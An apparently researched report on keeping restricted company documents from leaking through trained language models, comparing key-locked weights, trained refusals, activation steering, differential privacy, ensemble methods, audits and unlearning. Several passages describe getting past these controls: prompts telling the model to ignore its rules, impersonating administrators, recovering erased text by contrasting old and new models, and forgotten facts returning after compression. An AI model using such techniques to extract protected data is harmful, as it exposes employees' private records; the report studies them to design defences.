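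Tiered pretraining therefore trains both arrangements on public text from the beginning. The swappable weights learn only from the rearranged model, while the other 95% of weights learn from both. This trains the public arrangement to rely mainly on weights that the key never moves. Only the later fine-tuning uses the private documents, and it changes only the swappable weights. A penalty discourages any change in the public arrangement's predictions on public text.

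The main test of memorisation used a model with 180 million parameters and 400 invented biographies, each giving a person's age, profession, hobby and salary. The model recalled the facts perfectly with the key and none of them without it, even though training had repeated each fact about 650 times. In a version with 650 million parameters, private training on Spanish did not improve the model's Spanish when the key was absent.

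The team tried to break the protection. Training the public arrangement on half the biographies revealed nothing about the other half, and using up to 90% of the key gave almost no correct answers. However, private training had made many of the swappable weights in the published model smaller than their neighbours. A simple test based on size identified the swappable weights with an F1 score of 0.54 (1 is perfect), but it could not show which weights to swap with each other. El Feghali and colleagues offer no proof of security and say that stronger attacks need testing.

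Zero facts out of 400 is a strong result, but it doesn't establish non-interference. Both arrangements use the same weights, so changing one private salary changes some of those in the public model. The penalty keeps this effect small but doesn't remove it. Checking whether the model produces the right salary would also miss a slight rise in that salary's probability, which membership inference might detect.

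The method needs only about 6% more training steps to reach the same quality on public text. Its main benefit is that the developer can release one complete model and send authorised users a key of a few kilobytes. A company that runs the model on its own servers gains much less, because it can withhold an adapter just as easily. The company may even be worse off if a key leaks, since anyone with a copy of the weights could keep using the key until the company replaced the model.

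The team also built a version with three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish, in which each level includes the ones below it. This design suits ordered clearance levels such as confidential and secret, but not departments. If the company assigned the first level to Project X and the second to personnel files, the personnel staff could also unlock Project X.

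## One model trained on everything, with limits on what it reveals

The easiest system to build would be a single model that trains on all 17,000 documents and answers all 100 staff. Everyone would benefit from patterns in all the data. The model might help an engineer write a better incident report because it had also learned from 2,000 carefully worded personnel files. Small buckets would gain most. Separate adapters did badly on them in Jayaraman and colleagues' tests.

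In return, the company would give up the full-access rule, so disclosure would become unlikely instead of impossible. Published failure rates for the methods below range from zero to about one in four forbidden requests.

### Training a model to refuse

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, trained models to discuss a protected subject only when they receive a secret key. The key is a string of ten random tokens, which the service puts in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's question. The training examples pair each question with a full answer and a refusal. With the key present, the full answer is the preferred reply. Without it, the refusal is preferred if the question concerns the protected subject. Training then reduces this loss:

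loss = −log σ( β × ( log r(preferred reply) − log r(rejected reply) ) )

Here r is the model's current probability of producing a given reply, divided by its probability of producing that reply before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Of the two tests, the one more relevant to a company used 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each. The team first fine-tuned the models on all the answers, so the facts were in the parameters, and then used the key to protect the facts about 20 of the authors. The published scores imply these error rates.

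| Model | Protected questions answered without the key | Permitted questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17% | 3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 5% |

When the protected subject was medicine, the models answered fewer than 1% of the forbidden questions and refused no permitted ones. A medical question is easy to recognise from its wording, but a question about a protected author looks like one about any of the other 180 authors. The company's problem resembles the authors test, because a question about Daniel Voss looks like a question about any other technician.

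The team also tried 30 wrong keys and reports that the models refused every protected question. This seems inconsistent with the answers the models gave without a key. Another limit, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that one key gives only two levels of access. The company would need at least two keys, because its engineers and personnel staff are allowed to read different documents.

### Making the model write down its decision

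*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles several permissions at once. The system prompt lists the user's permissions, and before the model answers, it must write three short lines stating which permission the question needs, which permissions the user holds, and whether they match. The training examples include users with the right permission, users with a different one, and members of the public with none. If the permissions don't match, the example ends in a refusal.

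The difference between having the wrong permission and having none matters in an office, where the person asking usually has some access. Chain-of-Authorization compares its method with its own version of SudoLM, which used permission labels. When users had permission for a different subject, the SudoLM version answered between 79% and 100% of their questions about biological, chemical and computer weapons. Models using Chain-of-Authorization answered at most 0.14%, or one question in 732. When users had no permission, two of these models answered none of the questions, but the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B, answered 6.5%. Attempts to trick that model with an unusual style of request raised its rate to 9.1%.

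People with permission paid for this in accuracy. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same material.

| Test | Number of permissions | Change in accuracy for permitted users, across three models |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons questions | 3 | −2.2 to +1.5 points |
| General knowledge | 57 | −3.1 to −10.3 points |
| Supplied Wikipedia passages | 100 | −2.0 to −6.5 points |
| Supplied medical papers | 1,234 | −2.3 to −8.0 points |

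The written decision seems to control the reply. Inserting a false mismatch into any of the three lines raised the smallest model's refusal rate from 0% to 100%. A false match would worry the company more, and an ordinary question could produce one. If an engineer asks who could cover a night shift, the model would probably write that the question concerns rotas, find that the engineer may see rotas, and then advise against Voss because of what it learned from his warning letter. The method checks only the subject of the question, so it can miss restricted information that enters through the answer.

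### When the restricted text is in the prompt

Several studies that appear to test the same problem put the restricted information in the prompt, not in the model's parameters. This is easier to handle, because the company can leave a restricted document out of the prompt, as permission-based retrieval does. In that setting, control inside the model is useful only when one document mixes permitted and restricted details, such as a Project X plan with a column of salaries.

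In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a database, a list of what each role may see, and a question. The model had to write a database query or refuse. On databases from the collection used in training, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B let through 7% of the requests it should have refused, and 6% of its refusals were mistakes. On a different collection with larger databases, it let through 19%, and 44% of its refusals were mistakes. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 let through 25% on this second collection.

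Having a second model check each query worked better on the unfamiliar databases, but its refusals were less accurate with longer permission lists. With lists of about 2,700 characters, 14% of the refusals were wrong, and with lists of about 22,700 characters, 47% were. Some smaller models also wrote "Access Denied" and then supplied the query anyway. Current models would make fewer such mistakes, but a better solution is the program Klisura and colleagues used to mark the answers. It compared the tables and columns each query needed with those the role could see. A company can run the same comparison on every query without a language model.

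### Steering the model's internal state

While a model processes text, each layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Steering changes these activations as the model runs, without changing its parameters.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, found that telling a model about a user's permissions shifts its activations mostly along a few directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17 directions out of 4,096 accounted for 80% of the variation. Their method finds a small set of directions like these and trains a separate adjustment for each permission level. If h is the list of activations and R is a matrix that picks out the chosen directions:

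z = Rh

h(new) = h + α × Rᵀ(Wz + b − z)

W and b are the trained parameters for the user's permission level, and α sets the strength. If α is too low, restricted details get through, and if it is too high, permitted details are removed as well. An α of about 0.5 worked best.

The test used records from a medical organisation, with four staff roles and four permission levels for each role. The model received the record and had to leave out whatever the user was not allowed to see. ControlNet in the table is an earlier steering method.

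| Control | Llama 3.1 8B: answers that leaked | Llama: permitted facts included | Qwen 2.5 7B: answers that leaked | Qwen: permitted facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 80.7% | 97.0% | 70.9% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 77.5% | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 58.4% | 17.7% | 55.0% |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 81.0% | 2.5% | 78.2% |

When users told Llama to ignore its rules or pretended to be administrators, PERMIT's leak rate rose to 1.0%, compared with 14.0% for rules in the prompt. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they recommend PERMIT as an addition to existing access control, not a replacement.

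*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a version that needs no training. It averages the activations for sample questions from each department to get a reference point, or anchor. When a question arrives, the system measures how far its activations are from the anchor for the user's department. If they are close, the model answers normally. If they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the system moves them:

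h(new) = h + α × (c − h) − β × (sum of (cⱼ − h) over the forbidden departments)

Here c is the anchor for the user's department, and each cⱼ is the anchor for a department the user can't access. The researchers set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02, so the pull towards the permitted department is much stronger than the push away from the forbidden ones.

On 11,000 artificial questions about five departments, steering had a violation rate of 0.5% to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% for rules in the prompt. Between 75% and 84% of the answers gave permitted users what they needed, about the same as with rules in the prompt on two models and six points lower on the third. But users who impersonated someone from another department still succeeded 8% to 10% of the time. The violation rate counts restricted terms, so it could miss a restricted fact stated in different words. Because the models weren't trained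 on restricted documents, the study doesn't show whether steering can hold back a fact stored in the parameters.

*DP-Fusion* (2025) sets a mathematical limit on how much each marked group of words in a supplied document can change the probabilities of an answer. However, another program must first mark every sensitive word, and the analysis assumes that one group reveals nothing about another. Voss's absences and his final warning would probably break that assumption.

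### What differential privacy promises

For knowledge in the parameters, the best-known mathematical limit is differential privacy. It compares training on a collection D with training on a collection D′ that lacks one record. Take any set of possible trained models, and let p(D) and p(D′) be the probabilities that training produces a model in that set. The requirement is:

p(D) ≤ e^ε × p(D′) + δ

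and the same with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the result. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise. The number δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, normally well below one divided by the number of records.

With ε at 1, and ignoring δ, adding Voss's letter could multiply the chance that the model advises against him by at most about 2.7. Because this limit applies to the finished model, it doesn't weaken as people ask more questions, as a limit on each answer would.

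Training achieves this with two changes to the ordinary update. The program shrinks each document's gradient if it is longer than a fixed limit, C, and then adds random noise:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ + noise) / n

Here cᵢ is the gradient of document i after shrinking. The noise is large enough relative to C that nobody can reliably tell whether a particular document contributed.

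### Why a bucket is harder to protect than a record

What differential privacy protects depends on what counts as one record. According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Google trained its VaultGemma model to protect stretches of 1,024 tokens, while the paper's own experiments protected whole documents. A typical document in the example company has about 1,350 tokens, so it would span two of VaultGemma's units.

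A secret may also appear in many documents. Applying the definition one document at a time gives this limit for k documents:

p(D) ≤ e^(kε) × p(D′) + δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

Suppose ε is 1 and δ is one in a million, which are common choices in research. At 15 documents, the last term exceeds 1. Since no probability can be higher than 1, the formula gives no guarantee from that point on. The model may still not reveal the secret, but the guarantee can't cover 2,000 personnel files, or even the 40 sets of meeting notes that explain Project X's delay.

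In one training pass through the company's documents, Voss's letter appears in one of about 530 batches, so the noise has to hide one small contribution. Personnel files as a group appear in about 98% of the batches, usually several at a time. Noise strong enough to hide all of them would also hide what the personnel staff want the model to learn. *DOMBA* cites a 2022 study by Ginart and colleagues, which found that protecting a whole set of documents on one topic this way made the model perform too poorly to be practical.

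### Differential privacy with separate modules

A company can reduce the damage from noise by adding it only to a small part of the model that everyone shares. *NoEsis* (Romijnders, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy to train 32 extra vectors on documents from every bucket, and the model reads these vectors before each input. It then trains an ordinary adapter for each bucket, without noise, and gives it only to that bucket's users. Each adapter can store facts from its own bucket, while the shared vectors carry general patterns between buckets.

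The shared part has only about 25,000 parameters, so it needs much less noise than a whole model. The test used a code-writing model with 220 million parameters, with three programming languages as the buckets. The table shows how often each version predicted the next token correctly. All versions trained with noise used ε = 1.

| Method | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters, nothing shared | 68.3% | 60.2% | 64.2% |
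| NoEsis | 69.1% | 61.2% | 66.5% |
| One model for all three, with noise throughout | 36.1% | 23.5% | 18.3% |

Sharing helped most in Go, which had 2,000 training files compared with Python's 100,000. For the larger buckets, the gain was a point or less.

The team then tested whether someone using one language's version could tell which files from another language were in the training data. The worst case was testing for Java files through the Go version, where noise lowered the AUC from 0.654 to 0.557. Guessing would give 0.5, and separate adapters with nothing shared would reveal nothing. A large bucket therefore gains little from sharing, and some information still leaks. The guarantee also covers only one document at a time, so it would limit what the shared vectors reveal about Voss's letter but not about a pattern across many letters, such as the most common reason for warnings.

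*RAPTOR* (Dm, Le-Duc and colleagues, 2026) improves differential privacy for mixture-of-experts models. Earlier methods treated the whole model as one block, although its shared layers learn from every record and each expert learns from only a few. When the shared layers' gradients were large, these methods shrank the experts' gradients too, and the experts with the fewest records received mostly noise. RAPTOR gives the shared layers and the experts separate limits on gradient size and separate noise. It also assigns each record to one expert, so that updating every expert in a layer uses no more of the privacy budget than updating one.

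The team tested a model with eight experts per layer on four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. With ε at 1, RAPTOR scored 1.5 to 2.9 points higher than an adapter trained as a single block with the same protection. It scored 1.8 to 8.1 points lower than an adapter trained without noise. On one task, a strong membership inference test identified 3.0% of the training records at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. RAPTOR reduced this to 0.15% with ε at 1 and to 0.58% with ε at 8, although the other private methods leaked slightly less.

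RAPTOR's router assigns each record to an expert within the model, and everyone uses the same finished model. The term "role-aware" in its full title doesn't refer to staff roles. RAPTOR suits a company that wants to hide individual customers or patients from all users, but it can't keep Project X from the personnel staff.

### DOMBA: two models that have to agree

*DOMBA*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, describes a way to protect whole buckets. The researchers split the buckets into two halves and train a model on each. When someone asks a question, both models score every possible next token, and the system combines the scores so that a token needs support from both. This should block a secret that only one model has learned, while general knowledge, which both models have, still passes through.

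The method starts by calculating a relative probability:

relative probability of a token = its probability / the geometric mean of all the tokens' probabilities

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, and here it represents a typical token. The paper justifies this step with an example of four possible tokens. One model gives them probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the other gives them 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. By ordinary probabilities, the first model seems to have special information about the last three tokens, since it gives each of them ten times the probability that the second does. It makes more sense to say that the second model has information about the first token. Relative probabilities reflect this, because the first token's value is about 4 in the first model and 31 in the second.

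Now suppose one of the company's two models trained on Project X and the other on the personnel files, and both trained on the general documents. A canteen worker's question leads to the sentence "The factory will close in", and the next token could be "June". The Project X model gives "June" a relative probability of 50, and the personnel model gives it 1. The ordinary mean would be:

(50 + 1) / 2 = 25.5

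The secret would come through at half strength. The harmonic mean is:

2 × 50 × 1 / (50 + 1) ≈ 1.96

The harmonic mean of two numbers is never more than twice the lower one. If the Project X model gave "June" 5,000, the ordinary mean would rise to about 2,500, but the harmonic mean would stay just below 2. The system takes the harmonic mean for every token, then scales the results to add up to 100%. The researchers also tried taking the lower number instead, which would give 1 here. Their main results use this second method, which was slightly more secure but slightly worse at prediction.

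With only these two models, the engineers wouldn't get the date either. For each bucket, the researchers therefore train an extra version of the other half's model on that bucket. For the engineers, the company would fine-tune the personnel model on the Project X files. Both models would then give "June" a high probability, but only one would have been trained on Voss's warning. Each extra version can be an adapter, but every answer requires running two models, which roughly doubles the computation.

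### Film reviews and recipes

The experiments used 22,742 reviews of 50 films and 10,829 recipes for ten kinds of dish. Each film or kind of dish was a separate bucket. Cast members' names and unusual ingredients stood in for secrets. The base model was OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018, with 117 million parameters. The researchers chose it because a newer model might already contain information about the films.

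The evaluation measured perplexity (lower is better) on new text from the user's own bucket. To assess secrecy, it tested whether someone outside a bucket could tell that bucket's secret names or ingredients from ordinary ones.

| Model | Recipes: perplexity | Films: perplexity | Recipes: AUC for secrets | Films: AUC for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
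| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| One model per bucket | 27.9 | 54.2 | no leak by design | no leak by design |

DOMBA thus kept about nine-tenths of the advantage that a model trained on everything had over separate models for each bucket. This comparison somewhat overstates DOMBA's benefit, because each separate model started from a weak base model and was trained on only a few hundred to about 2,000 texts. In the example company, an engineer's separate model would be trained on 15,000 documents, including all the general ones, and would start from a much better base model.

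The researchers also planted a random seven-word phrase 30 times in each bucket. In the model trained on everything, only about one in 23,000 other phrases of that length was more likely than the planted recipe phrase, and about one in 270 million was more likely than the planted film review phrase. With DOMBA, the figures were about one in seven for recipes and one in five for film reviews. The DOMBA models had still learned something about the phrases, but far too little for anyone to guess them.

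The mathematical limit applies to each token separately, so increases in probability can multiply across a sequence. If each of ten tokens in a row were almost twice as likely as it should be, the whole sequence could become about 1,000 times as likely. The planted phrases show little sign of this, which is reassuring.

### When both halves contain the secret

DOMBA protects a secret only if it appears in just one half of the training data. The personnel files would probably contain redundancy plans for the factory, so the personnel model might give "June" a relative probability of 40. The harmonic mean of that and the Project X model's 50 is about 44, which is high enough to reveal the date to the canteen worker.

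The experiments show little about how often this would happen. The secret ingredients had to be at least ten times more common in one kind of dish than in the whole collection, so most belonged to one bucket by definition. Some actors presumably appeared in more than one of the 50 films, which may partly explain why the film secrets leaked more. The researchers hypothesise that organisations usually have enough unrelated subjects to divide cleanly, but leave this to future work.

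Dividing the buckets at random, as the experiments did, would be risky because a secret in two buckets has a 50% chance of ending up in both halves, and a secret in three has a 75% chance. The paper's remedy is to put buckets that share a secret in the same half. In the example company, that would put Project X and the personnel files together. The other model would have only the general documents, and staff without restricted access would get little more than a general model could offer.

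Larger companies have more buckets to divide, but also more connections between them. If 20 buckets form a chain in which each shares one secret with the next, those 19 shared secrets are enough to force all 20 buckets into the same half. Budgets, board papers and legal advice tend to create such links. A law firm with unrelated clients has a better chance of dividing its files into halves that share no secrets, as long as no two clients are in the same dispute or merger.

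A company can check the assumption before relying on the method. People who know its main secrets could write the beginnings of sentences that end in those secrets, then compare the two models' relative probabilities. If both are high, that secret has no protection. The test covers only the secrets that someone thinks of, and the people who run it must have permission to know them.

### Exact enforcement or a small, measured risk

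Bhatt and colleagues' full-access rule reflects the view that a system must enforce permissions exactly. Under that view, a model that usually withholds Voss's letter is no more acceptable than a file system that usually blocks access to it. An exact rule is also easier to check.

One reason to accept some risk is that exact systems fail too, for example when companies set the permissions on personnel files too loosely. Another is that separate models and adapters make answers worse every day, while a leak may never happen. A method like DOMBA could be a sensible compromise for old project reports that are restricted mostly out of habit.

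That argument requires a measured risk, and the published figures don't measure it well enough. Chain-of-Authorization made no mistakes in some of its 732-question tests. By a standard statistical rule, a perfect score is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.4%. If the 97 staff without full access each ask ten questions a day, and one question in 20 touches on restricted material, that rate would mean about one disclosure a week.

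The test questions are also easier than the ones that matter. They are direct requests for a protected fact, whereas the engineer who asks about a night shift doesn't know there is anything to protect. None of the tests of trained refusals covered restricted facts that slip into answers about something else. A company that hasn't tested for this on its own documents doesn't know how large a risk it is accepting. Voss would also bear most of the harm from a disclosure, while other people would get the benefits.

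The argument for exact enforcement is therefore much stronger for personnel files, but the other methods can still supplement it. The company could choose passages by permission and then use steering to catch restricted details inside them, so that a leak would require two separate failures. It could also keep facts in separate adapters and share only a small part trained with differential privacy, as NoEsis does. That would make most sense for a bucket with too few documents to train a good adapter alone, and only if the company could tolerate a slight leak of general patterns from the other buckets.

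## Auditing, changed permissions and deletion

All of these designs depend on good records, because a company can't correct a mistake without knowing which parameters it affected. The parameters also stay the same as permissions keep changing after training.

### What an auditor has to establish

Suppose Daniel Voss complains that the assistant told an engineer about his final warning. An auditor needs to answer three questions.

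| Question | Records that answer it |
|---|---|
| Which documents trained which parameters? | A signed list of the training files for each model, adapter or expert, with a hash of every file and of the finished parameters |
| Which parameters took part in the answer? | A log of the model version, the modules that ran and any passages the system retrieved |
| Who was allowed to receive it? | The login record, the access policy applied, the people who saw the answer, and the access lists in force that day |

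A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. If the log shows that the base model and the Project X adapter produced the answer, the auditor looks for the hash of Voss's letter in both training lists. A match means that the company trained those parameters on a file the engineer may not read. An email quoting the letter would have a different hash, so the auditor also has to search the text of the training files.

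The access lists need dates because today's list doesn't show what the engineer was allowed to read in May. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends keeping the history of training data in a signed, append-only ledger. Staff can add entries but can't alter old ones, and whoever revises a document signs the new version. The guidance is mainly about tampering, but the same ledger would help an auditor trace Voss's letter. It should store hashes instead of the documents, or the company could never fully erase a file.

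### What "access was enforced" can mean

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, separate three claims that are easy to confuse. They froze Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, and added 16 private experts to each of two layers. They then trained only the new experts, on examples of using software tools. For each request, the service decides from trusted login data whether the private experts are available. It applies that decision before the router chooses:

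score used = router's score + mask

The mask is 0 for experts the request may use and minus infinity for all others, so the router can never select a forbidden expert. In those two layers, permitted requests use only the private experts, and all other requests use only the original ones.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests without permission run no private expert | 96 denied requests, many of them attempts to get around the rule | No private expert ran |
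| Private training changes only the private experts | Comparison of the other parameters before and after training | No change in any of three training runs |
| The private experts improve answers for permitted users | Three sets of tool-use tasks | Gains of 5 and 21 percentage points on two sets, none on the third |

Any of these can hold without the others. On the third set of tasks, permitted users succeeded 14.4% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the original model, although the access control worked perfectly. A company could therefore pass a strict audit even if the module doesn't help its users.

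The company also needs to know whether the public part of the model lacks the restricted ability, which Huang and Singh don't claim. If someone had put Voss's letter among the general documents, the log would correctly show that no personnel module ran, but the answer could still reveal his warning.

The team checked the log against separate counters attached to every private expert. The log and the counters both recorded 11,616 inputs. Such checks matter because a module can still run when its switch is off. When the team put an adapter of similar size behind a permission switch, parts of the adapter ran 1,225 times with access denied, compared with 2.9 million times with access allowed. An auditor who looked only at the switch would have missed those 1,225 runs. They don't show that anything leaked, and a different way of disabling the adapter might prevent them.

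Comparing answers is a less reliable test. On one set of tasks, 99 of 100 answers to denied requests differed from answers the original model had produced separately, even though no private expert had run. Small differences in how a server groups and schedules its calculations can change the wording.

### Failures outside the weights

Huang and Singh's guarantee depends on components outside the model: the login and policy services, the program that turns a policy into a mask, the routing code, the signed records of model versions, the separation of caches, and the logging. Anyone who can alter one of these may be able to defeat the protection, so the auditor has to examine them too.

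The key-value cache can leak restricted information between users. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Some services reuse these results when another request begins with the same text. If the personnel module was active during an executive's conversation, the stored results reflect what that module learned. An engineer whose request reused them could receive personnel information even though the module never ran for that request. Huang and Singh label each cache with the access decision and model version, and the service rejects a cache whose labels don't match the request.

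Servers also process several people's requests in one batch. If the access switch applied to the whole batch, one executive's request could unlock the private experts for everyone else in it. In tests with batches of eight that alternated permitted and denied requests, each request kept its own permission. The service also refused access when the permission data was missing or in the wrong format, such as the word "true" entered as text.

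These tests covered one private group of experts. The example company has two restricted buckets, so it would have to repeat the tests for every combination of buckets. Huang and Singh also didn't analyse whether response times or memory use could reveal anything.

### An engineer leaves Project X

Revoking an engineer's access to Project X is the easiest change to handle. It requires no retraining, because the documents stay in their bucket and everyone still using the Project X model is allowed to read them. With retrieval, an administrator only has to remove the engineer from the group. With separate models, the service stops offering the engineer the Project X model, and with adapters or experts, it stops loading the Project X module for that engineer.

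With a shared model, the only change would be to tell the model that the engineer now has fewer permissions. Access control would then depend entirely on the model's refusals. As a former project member, the engineer knows the project's code names and may remember how its reports begin, so they could get around those refusals and extract text more easily than most users.

The administrator also has to close other routes of access, such as open sessions and downloaded copies of the adapter, and can easily miss one. For example, according to Microsoft's administrator guide for Copilot Tuning, withdrawing someone's permission to tune agents stops further tuning but leaves existing agents available under their sharing settings, which the administrator must change separately.

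Revoking access to one document can be harder than revoking access to a whole project. If the engineer stays on the project but loses access to one report, perhaps because it concerns a relative's firm, a retrieval system can withhold only that report. The other designs must withhold the whole Project X model or module from the engineer until the company retrains it without the report.

### A personnel file turns up in the general bucket

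Suppose someone discovers, three weeks after training, that Voss's letter was in a folder open to all staff. The 87 people who are not allowed to read personnel files have been using parameters trained on the letter.

With retrieval, the company corrects the letter's permissions, updates the index and clears any stored answers that used the letter. The auditor can see in the log who received passages from it. A model trained on the letter keeps no such record, so the auditor would have to search three weeks of chats for signs of a disclosure.

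If the company has separate models, it must withdraw the general and Project X models, because both were trained on the letter and have users who aren't allowed to read it. The personnel and executives' models were also trained on the letter, but all their users are allowed to read it. To replace the withdrawn models, the company has to retrain the general model on the remaining 9,999 documents, then copy it and train the copy on the 5,000 Project X files.

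Adapters do no better here, because the base model that everyone shares was trained on the letter. The Project X adapter also needs retraining, since it was trained on top of that base. The personnel staff and executives could keep the old version for now, but putting everyone back on one base model would require retraining on all 17,000 documents.

If a design like FlexOlmo gives the general documents their own expert, and the company has skipped the joint router training, only that expert needs replacing. The company could also give the general documents their own adapter on a base model trained only on public data, for a similar benefit, but most staff with restricted access would then need two adapters at once, which worked badly in Jayaraman and colleagues' tests.

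### A document must be erased

Suppose instead that the letter was in the right bucket all along, but Voss wins an appeal and the company has to erase it. Then nobody, not even the personnel staff, may keep using parameters trained on the letter. The table compares how many documents the company would have to retrain on after each event, assuming it made its separate models by copying the general one.

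| Design | Personnel file found in the general bucket | Personnel file erased |
|---|---|---|
| Permission-based retrieval | 0 | 0 |
| Separate models | 14,999 | 8,998 |
| Adapters on a shared base | 14,999, or 17,000 to restore one base | 1,999, or 8,998 if the executives have a combined adapter |
| Separately trained experts | 9,999 | 1,999 |
| One shared model | retraining would not restore separation | 16,999 |

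With separate models, the company has to retrain on 8,998 restricted files, because both the personnel model (1,999 remaining files) and the executives' model (6,999) were trained on the letter. A misplaced file hardly matters in the shared model, which trains on every personnel file anyway. The company could only train that model to refuse more questions.

Retraining on 1,999 documents takes little compute, but testing and deploying the result may take a lot of work. A company would probably handle erasure requests in batches and switch off the affected module if a request can't wait.

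### Retraining only the affected part

The idea of limiting each document to one part of a system predates current language models. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models vote on every answer. Each model learns from its shard one slice at a time, and the program saves a copy of the model's parameters before adding each slice. To remove a record, the operator restores the copy saved just before that record's slice and retrains from there without the record.

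If the company trained its personnel adapter in ten stages and Voss's letter first appeared in the eighth, it would need to repeat only the last three.

Bourtoule and colleagues count removal as exact if adding a record and then removing it produces each possible model with the same probability as never using the record. They compare probabilities because training is partly random, so the same data can produce different parameters each time. For the same reason, nobody can prove removal by inspecting the parameters, and the proof has to come from the record of how the company trained them.

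With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled removals 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data greatly reduced the loss of accuracy, so SISA may work better for a company that fine-tunes a bought base model.

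*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove records without retraining at the moment of removal. The method divides the fine-tuning documents into slices. It trains the part of an adapter in one layer on the first slice, the part in the next layer on the first two slices, and so on. To remove a record from the third of four slices, the operator switches off the third and fourth parts and keeps the first two. Removing a record from the first slice would disable the whole adapter, so the method trains several versions with the slices in different orders. A version that used the affected slice last would lose only one part. The method can't remove anything from the base model.

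Exact removal can still fail if the old model survives. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, retrained models without certain texts, then combined the old and new versions' predictions to exaggerate the difference between them:

log q = log p(new) + w × ( log p(old) − log p(new) )

Here p is the probability each version gives the next token, and w, which is greater than 1, sets how far to exaggerate. Given the first half of each removed news text, the small model Phi-1.5 completed 10.1% exactly before retraining and 0.4% after. Using both versions together raised the figure to 22.4%. For Llama 2 7B, the increase over the old model alone was smaller, from 38.4% to 43.8%.

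The company should therefore delete the old adapter, its backups and any saved copies that include the erased file. It can keep the training list and hashes for the auditor. An employee who had saved the old model's token probabilities could still try the attack, though an ordinary chat window doesn't show those probabilities.

### Unlearning without retraining

Approximate unlearning changes the finished parameters to reduce a document's influence. It is the only quick option for a shared model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step. If g is the gradient for Voss's letter:

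θ(new) = θ(old) + η × g

The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting the letter. Most methods also train on other documents to protect the model's general ability. No method is guaranteed to remove all of the letter's influence, and recent tests suggest that some often remains.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that harmless later training brought removed facts back. They made a model forget the names of some invented authors, then fine-tuned it on other material. Training on questions in the same form about different authors restored the forgotten names more readily than training on other facts about the same authors. With one unlearning method, the names came back completely. This is a serious problem for the company, because its warning letters presumably follow a template. If it made the model forget Voss's letter in March, training on other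 people's letters in April could bring the contents back. In the study, rewording the text in many different ways before unlearning made the forgetting last better.

Removed facts can also return when a company compresses a model by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before compression and 83% afterward. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested adapters on Llama 3 8B. When compressed, the model's accuracy on supposedly forgotten questions rose from 0.8% to 15.1% with one method and from 2.8% to 26.2% with another. Their own method kept it below 5%, but accuracy on the questions the model was meant to remember also fell to about 5%, compared with more than 50% for most other methods.

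Compression doesn't always undo the removal. Khan and Sohel didn't see the same recovery when they merged the adapter into the model first. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method whose results largely survived 4-bit compression, though the method made the model somewhat less useful. An auditor has to test the exact version that answers staff questions, because results from the uncompressed model may not apply to it.

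Unlearning sometimes appears to succeed only because it has broken the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that a modest amount of retraining raised accuracy on removed material by 27 and 30 percentage points for two methods that had left the rest of the model largely intact. Models that recovered little of the material after heavy general changes had mostly stopped working properly.

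An ordinary employee can't retrain or compress the company's model, so these results don't show that an engineer could recover the letter by asking the model for it. But the company does both as routine maintenance. Approximate unlearning is useful while proper retraining is under way, but it is weak evidence that the company has erased anything.

### What inherits a document's permissions

Erasing a letter or restricting it has little effect if copies and derived material keep the old permissions. A safe default is to treat everything the company makes from restricted documents like a saved summary, and show it only to people who may read every source. For models, this is Bhatt and colleagues' full-access rule. NSA's guidance is that AI output should generally have the same classification as the input data. If training documents count as input, only the three executives may see answers from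 the executives' model, even an answer about the canteen menu. With retrieval, an answer based on a rota and a Project X plan could go to any engineer, because the log lists its sources.

Strict inheritance would therefore restrict a lot of harmless text. The company can reduce this by sending each question to the least restricted model that can answer it. Someone with authority over the documents can also read an individual answer and release it, but adapters should always keep the permissions of their bucket.

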